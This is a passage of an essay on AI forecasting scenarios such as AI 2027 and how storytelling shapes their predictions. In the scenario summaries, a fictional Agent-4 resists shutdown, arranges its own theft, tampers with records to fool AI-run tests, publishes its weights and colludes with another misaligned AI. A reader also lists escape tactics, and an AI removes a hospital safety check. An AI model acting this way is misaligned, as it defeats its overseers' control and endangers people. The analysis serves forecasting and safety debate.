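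Writers can illustrate a change that nobody decides with a small invented example. A government that gets most of its money by taxing salaries has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If it can get the same money from a few AI companies, that reason weakens, even if every minister still means well. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this government, so a reader who finds it implausible can replace it with another and check whether the argument still works. Readers can't replace the committee in *AI 2027* this way, because the rest of each ending follows from its vote.

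This technique probably shows the mechanism best, because the writer states each link openly and readers can dispute the links one at a time. But an argument organized by institution doesn't make readers wonder what happens next, so people who already care about the question will read it, but others may not get far.

Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future" follows several threads through a dated timeline. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he would love to see more scenarios of this quality. He said it goes period by period and covers "the range of different important subplots", including politics, "life for ordinary people", what the AIs can do and why, and alignment. He faults some weaker scenarios for skipping large parts of the timeline or leaving important questions unanswered.

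A writer who follows several threads can show people losing work in one passage and the political response in another, without making anyone the hero. This suits diffuse change better than a single plot does. But readers see only one thread at a time, so they have to remember the others to understand how the threads interact, and this gets harder as the history gets longer.

### A memo from June 2028

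The most widely read of the six may be *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Alap Shah and Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, looking back on an economic collapse. Citrini Research calls it a scenario and not a prediction, and the AIs in it don't seize power, so it is neither a scenario forecast nor a takeover scenario in the sense used here. But the collapse is a diffuse process, and the memo opens with a statistic where a thriller might introduce a character: "The unemployment rate printed 10.2% this morning".

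In the memo, AI lets companies replace office workers, and they spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers have less to spend, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more jobs to protect their profits. Citrini Research calls this a negative feedback loop "with no natural brake". (Engineers would call it a positive one, since each round strengthens the next.)

The memo uses a real company, ServiceNow, to show how the loop works. ServiceNow charges for its software by the number of users, so when its customers cut 15 percent of their staff in the scenario, they also cancel 15 percent of their licenses. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. The process hurts the company, and the company's response helps drive it, which helps readers connect individual decisions with the overall result. Citrini Research also states the connection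 outright: "Each company's individual response was rational. The collective result was catastrophic."

The memo uses numbers to show how companies can keep buying AI even as the economy shrinks and their sales fall. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

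Citrini Research describes one typical worker, a friend of the narrators who earned $180,000 a year as a senior product manager at Salesforce. She loses her job, searches for six months, and then earns $45,000 driving for Uber. Citrini Research immediately says that her story matters less than "the second-order math", and asks readers to multiply it by a few hundred thousand workers.

A story about one typical worker can conceal much of what causes the crash. If 300,000 people each lose $135,000 a year, their combined loss is about $40 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of an American economy of about $30 trillion. That is far too little to cause the crash by itself. The crash also depends on these workers pushing down the pay of existing drivers, and on people who still have jobs spending less. Citrini Research includes such effects, but a reader who remembers only the product manager will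 miss the most important part of the argument. The memo does give enough numbers for readers to check the total.

Citrini Research's memo has a turning point of a kind. Mastercard reports in April 2027 that growth in its purchase volume has slowed, partly because AI shopping agents are finding better prices. Citrini Research calls this report "the point of no return", though nobody at Mastercard has decided anything. The report gives a date to a change that has already happened through millions of purchases, so the memo gets some of the drama of a decisive moment without inventing a decision-maker.

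Looking back from 2028 also makes explanation feel natural. In a chronicle that moves forward, the writer has to let readers notice connections or interrupt the story to point them out. A memo written after a disaster is meant to explain what went wrong, so its narrators can describe the whole loop near the start and still give readers a reason to continue. The disadvantage is that hindsight makes every step seem inevitable, including those that might well have gone differently.

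### What the memo's success shows

Stories can spread without a protagonist, though many writers assume they can't. Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday, February 22, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported its contents the next day and included at least one link in its mechanism, the idea that AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would turn to. On Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

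By Thursday the large trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that the memo had "gripped Wall Street" and reported the firm's view that the real problem was ignorance of macroeconomics. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) replied with a memo bearing the same fictional date, in which unemployment is 3.1 percent and the market barely reacts. An opponent could reverse the story by changing the opening statistic and the assumptions behind it, without needing a different hero.

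The memo's effect on prices is less certain. According to a comment on a forum post about it, also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, American Express fell 7.2 percent on Monday, DoorDash 6.6 percent and Mastercard 5.8 percent, while the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent. The memo describes all three companies losing business to AI, which fits with it having frightened investors. But Bloomberg notes that fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the past year, so some investors may have been looking for a reason to sell.

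This case shows that a story can reach a wide public without a protagonist, but not how often such stories succeed or whether this one would have spread further with one. Citrini Research had advantages that most writers about AI lack. According to the forum post, it was already the most popular finance publication on Substack, a newsletter platform. Its story also named companies whose shares were owned by its readers, who stood to lose money if it was right.

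The memo is also only a partial exception. It has no central character, but its narrator, "we", has a friend at Salesforce and some regrets about what the firm failed to see. Its companies struggle and fail, and its AI agents go "looking for bigger paperclips". Heider and Simmel's viewers saw triangles as characters, so some readers could surely see DoorDash as one. The memo is therefore better evidence that a story can work without a hero or a decisive choice than that it can work without any characters.

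### Readers with nothing to decide

These techniques share a drawback: they often give readers no moment at which to act. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. In Citrini Research's memo, companies under threat from AI adopt it faster than anyone, and the narrators ask, "What else were they supposed to do?" A reader who accepts this may conclude that nobody can do anything, whereas *AI 2027* at least includes a vote that readers can want to go differently.

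Such a story can also hide decisions that people made or failed to make. One commenter under the forum post asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't end the crisis by creating money and giving it to the public. Another replied that "The Fed Can" and "The Fed Will" are very different claims. That is a fair defense of the story, but it means the collapse depends partly on officials doing too little. In the memo, the government is only starting to consider proposals by June 2028. A scene about that delay might have shown more fairly who was responsible.

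The best reply to the complaint is that the lack of a decisive moment may be accurate. If a change comes from thousands of small acts, a writer who adds a decisive meeting suggests a remedy that wouldn't work, such as replacing the directors in the earlier example of testing times.

A story without a decisive moment can still suggest a remedy, though usually a less exciting one. Critch compares the process he describes to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person away. For the production web, he suggests reducing competitive pressure across the economy as well as making individual AI systems safer. Legislators could work on this, but Critch doesn't say in the story when they should start or which law would be enough.

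Whether readers can act on a scenario also depends on who they are, as it did with Shell's scenarios. Citrini Research wrote its memo for investors and hoped to help them prepare better for unlikely disasters. Nobody in the memo can stop the collapse, but an investor who believed it could sell shares. Product managers who read it had no such easy way to protect themselves.

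## How far the story form has changed the forecasts

Kokotajlo wrote about the future as a plain chronicle in 2021, so he could have written *AI 2027* in 2025 without a committee vote. The rewriting and the war games give some reason to suspect that storytelling influenced the scenario, but they don't show that it did. Better evidence comes from six simplifications in the scenario that its authors or critics have discussed. The authors may have made each one because it improved the story, because it made the future easier to reason about, or because they believed it was accurate.

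### One company in front

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals at the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. According to the scenario, OpenBrain is fictional to avoid singling out a real company. That does not explain its lead, since the scenario could have used three fictional companies just as easily.

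In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher who does not speak for the whole institute calls it "very wrong" to put a front-runner's competitors three months or more behind. Rivals catch up because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. The researcher adds that Kokotajlo's team expects the gaps to widen, because a company with better AI can use it to speed up its research.

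A reader in *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* also asks why OpenBrain's dominance is inevitable when small competitors often grow to rival a market leader. Someone replies that OpenBrain leads by definition, since the name means whichever company is ahead. But the size of its lead is a separate claim, and the committee scene depends on it. If two rivals were a month behind, a vote to stop using Agent-4 would stop only one of several such systems.

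The team seems to have given one company the lead because it believed this would happen. It had a mechanism in mind, and it later graded the lead as a failed prediction, which would be odd if the lead were only a plot device. But the belief was also convenient, because a story with one leading company needs only one dangerous AI, one memo and one committee.

### The year 2027

While the team was working on the scenario, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other team members' medians fell in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning it is faster than about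 four in five of the futures they considered.

The story form affected the forecast in a small way, by making it harder to update. A forecaster can change a date in a spreadsheet in seconds. Delaying the month-by-month story by a year would have moved the committee's vote to October 2028, a few weeks before a presidential election, and the authors would have had to rewrite the politics around it.

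However, nobody seems to have kept 2027 because it was more exciting than 2028. The writers' beliefs and the work of rewriting explain the date well enough, and Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed the difference in the scenario's first note.

### A committee within a month

The White House sets up the Oversight Committee in October 2027, and its ten members vote that month. The reader who questioned OpenBrain's dominance has never seen the White House notice a problem, make a plan, gather ten people and hold a committee vote that fast. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* suggests imagining instead that the President privately consults nine people and does what the majority recommends.

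Presidents can act quickly in an emergency. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy assembled a group of advisers on the day he learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade within a week. He made the decision himself, so the case is closer to the reader's version than to a committee deciding by six votes to four.

The MIRI reviewer finds an oversight committee plausible but doubts that a newspaper report would alarm people so suddenly. The reviewer predicts that many serious people would call the report exaggerated and go back to worrying about China. The reviewer is also generally wary of stories in which a country "wakes up" to AI, arguing that most people change their minds gradually and that a gradual shift underlies most apparent cascades.

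The team's beliefs about research do require a quick decision. If OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week, a committee that takes six months to form would be far too late. But the same beliefs also allow a story in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 while officials are still choosing the committee's members, leading to something like the race ending without anyone having voted for it. If governments usually need months to set up a committee, this version fits the team's premises at least as well as the published one.

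Kokotajlo and Lifland admit to inventing a different institutional detail, the type of contract through which the government works with OpenBrain, for the sake of concreteness. They say in a note that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely type. They could have invented the committee and its vote for the same reason. Concreteness seems a better explanation here than it does for the date or the lead, but this is an inference, because no author has given a reason for the committee's speed.

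### Locking Agent-4's memory

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 does nothing effective to stop OpenBrain from locking its shared memory. A reader objected online that Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, should have prepared for this. The reader suggested that it could have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of Agent-4, or leaked damaging information about committee members who favored caution.

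Kokotajlo replied that this was the best objection the team had received. He had already thought of the problem but left the story unchanged because he could see several ways it might make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but much worse at corporate politics. The committee might order the lock without Agent-4 finding out in time. An earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. He added that players in the war games had never tried the reader's strategies.

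The authors had claimed to write down what was most likely to happen next, but Kokotajlo kept this event because it could happen, which is a lower standard.

In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo describes plot holes as a benefit of writing scenarios, because a writer who cannot fix them learns that the imagined future is less plausible than it seemed. He came close to applying that lesson to the memory lock when he accepted that part of the objection might count against the slowdown ending as a whole. Yet the ending stayed as it was, and the published scenario does not mention its lead author's doubts about this step.

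In a later comment, which AI Futures Project published with its 2026 scenario, he is blunter and admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. The MIRI reviewer makes the same complaint and expects that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* on the internet and taken precautions.

The team probably made this simplification because the story needed it, not because they thought events would go that way. They wanted an ending in which humans keep control, and that would have been much harder to reach if Agent-4 had fought back competently.

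### No wars and no scandals

Almost everything that happens in *AI 2027* is connected with AI. MIRI's reviewer calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and lists events that might interrupt it, including tariffs on computer chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, and the discovery that the head of an important company is a criminal.

The omission results from choosing the most likely next step. Suppose 20 independent shocks each have a 5 percent chance of happening before the end of 2027. A writer who considers them one at a time will leave out all 20, because each will probably not happen. But the chance that none happens is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the writer has left out every shock when at least one was likely.

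Adding a shock does not solve the problem. The reviewer points out that including a couple of strange events would make a scenario's level of strangeness more realistic, but those particular events would probably not occur.

*AI 2027* does leave room for a crisis. In February 2027, AI rises to second among the administration's priorities, and Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the first is whatever crisis is happening at the time, such as a new war in the Middle East or an arms buildup around Taiwan. The scenario doesn't specify which crisis it is, and the crisis has little effect on the plot.

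A thriller writer would probably have used that war. Leaving it vague makes the story less exciting, so modelling convenience explains the smoothness better than a desire for drama does. But the vagueness still helps the committee scene, because officials managing a war might have had no time for Agent-4 in October.

The smoothness also biases the dates toward being too early. The reviewer argues that surprises can delay AI by much more than they can speed it up, because a breakthrough might bring it forward by some months while a war or firm regulation could set it back by years. The reviewer predicts that people will look back on the scenario as too fast because some unlikely event will have slowed AI down.

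### An ending chosen in advance

The team wrote the slowdown ending with a result in mind, unlike the race ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that the slowdown ending was more difficult because they were "trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a bad starting position.

The MIRI reviewer considers the slowdown ending an exercise in hope, and accepts it if it is labeled as one, but says it contains "wildly optimistic miracles". One is that the American and Chinese leaders take misalignment seriously. The reviewer argues that politicians, who are used to managing people, would ask for better oversight of Agent-4 rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. Another is that the two countries coordinate. The reviewer expects that if one side paused, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would move the models to other countries.

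The authors' purpose explains this ending, but adding it may have changed the committee scene more than any other simplification did. In a scenario with only the race ending, a committee that voted to keep using Agent-4 would have been one more group that failed to stop OpenBrain. With two endings, the same vote decided whether humanity survived. The authors could give the vote this role just by looking for a place where the story could divide, without changing their estimate of the committee's importance.

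### Three companies, and an Agent-4 that resists

In January 2026 AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that reverses two of these simplifications and so is something like a natural experiment. Steven Veld wrote it during a research training program, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are one month behind at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld kept the year 2027 because changing too many things at once would make the comparison harder to interpret.

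Because they are competing, the companies sell their agents early. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from the software that dispenses medicine at a group of hospitals, and four patients die. People who are already angry about unemployment protest in several states, and Congress passes a law that makes companies hand over their models for national security testing. So the public and the government are worried well before a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 in October.

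Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, covers up the theft, and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. In the United States, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

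In *AI 2027*, this would have led to the happy ending, but here Agent-4 has already escaped. In November it publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a model) so that any government with enough computers can run it, and more than a dozen do. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacenter brings the world close to war, the three AIs negotiate a deal. Elara-3 and its human allies get a quarter of the universe beyond Earth, and the two misaligned AIs get the rest.

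| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Three-company scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months at the end of 2025 | 1 month at the start of 2027 |
| Who decides about Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee, by 6–4 | The President, after tests run by AIs |
| What Agent-4 does | Nothing effective | Arranges its own theft and publishes its weights |
| Who receives the computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
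| How it ends | American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain, and humans stay in control | Three AIs strike a bargain, and humans lose three-quarters of space |

The leak and an American decision about Agent-4 in October 2027 remain after both changes, but the committee vote does not. In Veld, the White House doesn't create an Oversight Committee until November, after the President has made the decision. This suggests that the vote was replaceable, and that Kokotajlo's team finds it much harder to imagine these events without an important choice by the American executive.

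That choice also affects the ending less than it did before. AI systems now take several of the decisive steps, and the President's order closes off only one of Agent-4's options. If Veld's Agent-4 is the more realistic one, as Kokotajlo seems to think, the original scenario overstated how much humans could achieve by voting to slow down.

The experiment is flawed because Veld changed the number of rivals and Agent-4's behavior at the same time. He also made alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Veld attributes the early sales and the greater variety of AIs to competition, and the arranged theft clearly comes from Agent-4's resistance. The ending is harder to attribute to a single change. Elaris succeeds in aligning its model partly because more companies means more chances of success, and partly, as Veld says, because he is more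 optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

He was surprised that the story ended so much like the slowdown. He had tried two other endings, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity comes from "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or from his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of an AI that enforces the bargain from *AI 2027*. Because Kokotajlo and Lifland helped select the events, the agreement between the two scenarios is only weak evidence that it reflects a feature of reality.

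Veld considers it plausible that the bargain would collapse, in which case the misaligned AIs would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely, and he wrote the one where the bargain holds largely because it is "more tractable to model". This simplification made forecasting easier and had little to do with entertaining readers. Kokotajlo comments that the result feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that such things happen quite often in the war games.

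### How the 2021 chronicle fared

Forecasts can also be checked against what happened. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years 2022 to 2024, and counts 19 as totally correct. Its yearly figures add up to nine ambiguous or partly correct predictions and seven wrong ones, although its printed totals are eight and six. The predictions were less accurate for later years, with seven of the nine for 2022 totally correct, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024.

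The technical predictions were the most accurate. Kokotajlo expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model by 2023, and later to stop concentrating on size and let models work for longer before answering. In his interview with Collier, he says he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He also correctly predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026, but he expected faster progress on chip factories than there was.

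He was right that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. He did worse on politics and the media, where he had predicted a flood of AI propaganda and a divided internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong about both, but is unsure about the propaganda because the people who run bots don't publish their results.

He says his prediction about the internet failed because he assumed a political trend would continue. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favor the left, so he expected them to do this more effectively with AI and conservatives to build their own systems in response. Instead, many companies stopped, some sided with Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

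These mistakes do not fit the usual complaint about stories. The chronicle has no hero and no decisive meeting, and one of its clearest failures was predicting a diffuse process that did not happen, partly because one rich man bought a company. A forecaster who avoids protagonists can still be wrong about institutions, and may be more likely to overlook cases where one person changes the outcome.

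### How AI 2027 fared in its first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026 and estimated that progress on its numerical predictions for 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described. They thought most of the other predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
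| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead over American rivals, end of 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent. However, seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI systems can do.

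*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more generous about the coding test. It points out that another model scored 82 percent at the end of September, three points short of the prediction and a month late. It also gives 80 percent for the August model that Lifland and Kokotajlo credit with 74.5, so people can disagree about what happened even when a prediction is numerical.

AI's speedup of AI research is also behind the scenario's estimate, mostly because AI Futures Project has since lowered its figure for early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which software developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. AI Futures Project says its original figure was too high because this study had not come out when it published the scenario.

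If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes most of 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. But one of the graders later reported, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction. By the summer of 2026, the team's timelines had also become slightly shorter.

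All of this concerns trends. The scenario's 2025 entries say very little about institutions, and they include no presidents or committees whose actions could be checked. Their main claim about an institution, that OpenBrain had a lead, was wrong, though even that claim is hard to grade. A commenter under the February post asked how the authors could score a lead without saying which company had it, when different companies are ahead at different things.

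The good marks for the 2025 predictions are evidence that Kokotajlo's team forecasts technology well, and they should make readers take the arrival of something like Agent-4 more seriously. They are hardly evidence about the vote. That prediction is almost entirely institutional, and Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests giving his institutional predictions less weight than his technical ones.

The events of 2026 have differed from the scenario's leak and vote. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, four days passed after Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.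 Axios reported in August that OpenAI had later paused some of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved a planned model after internal safety tests. The public learned of the first incidents from a victim and the companies themselves rather than from a whistleblower, and company managers made several limited decisions where the scenario has a committee make one. This looks more like a repeated choice than a single turning point. It doesn't refute the scenario, whose leak is still a year away and concerns a much more capable system. A series of incidents like these could well lead a government to set up a committee.

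### Tests that could separate plot from forecast

Some of these questions can be tested before 2027. Forecasters could read *AI 2027* up to the leak, then estimate the chance that humans lose control if the decision about Agent-4 belongs to the committee, the President, OpenBrain's board or a court, with everything else unchanged. If their estimates hardly differ, the committee is just a convenient choice of decision-maker. If they say 70 percent for the board and 45 percent for a court, they believe that it matters who decides, and a writer has good reason to be specific about it.

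Another test would be to remove the meeting, so that nobody writes a memo and OpenBrain goes on giving Agent-4 a little more authority each week. If forecasters put the chance of a takeover at 72 percent without the meeting and 68 percent with it, the meeting would lower the chance by four percentage points. That is far less than a reader would guess from the two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and one in which humans stay in control. If the figures were 72 and 40 percent, the meeting would matter enough to justify its place in the story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could estimate both chances in an afternoon. Their estimates would show how much they believe the meeting matters, but not whether they are right.

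Testing whether writing a story changes a forecast would take longer, because the same people would have to write both a story and a chronicle. Twenty forecasters could start from identical premises. Ten would write a chronicle with one entry for each quarter, then a story with scenes a month later. The other ten would write the story first. Before and after each piece, everyone would record a median date, a probability of takeover and the events they considered most important. People who did not know the purpose of the experiment would then count the turning points and note who was acting in each.

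If the stories contained more votes and meetings but the dates and probabilities stayed the same, the story form would be affecting the cast but not the forecast. If the probabilities changed too, the problem would be more serious. The order of writing matters because someone who has already invented a committee for a story may also put it in the chronicle. With only 20 people, the experiment would detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one.

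Two more stories could also make Veld's scenario a better experiment. One would have two close rivals and an Agent-4 that gives in, and the other would have one dominant company and an Agent-4 that resists. Together with the slowdown ending and Veld's own story, they would cover all four combinations, provided the authors kept Veld's smaller changes the same throughout. Different authors should write the stories without seeing one another's endings, or they might copy the bargain between AIs again.

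As an easier option, MIRI's reviewer suggests that Kokotajlo compile statistics from his notes on the war games, showing how many were decided by a leak, how many by a government decision, and how many ended without either. A low number of government decisions would suggest that the authors added the decisive meeting when they wrote the story, but a high number would mean little because the games favor presidents anyway.

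Scenario writers could also make numerical forecasts about institutions, as they already do for revenue and test scores. *AI 2027* gives dates and figures for what AI systems will be able to do, but no probability that a government body will vote on whether to stop one. It could add that probability, along with others for a leak by an employee and for a committee forming within a month. At the end of 2027, the forecast of the vote could be graded in the same table as the revenue forecast.
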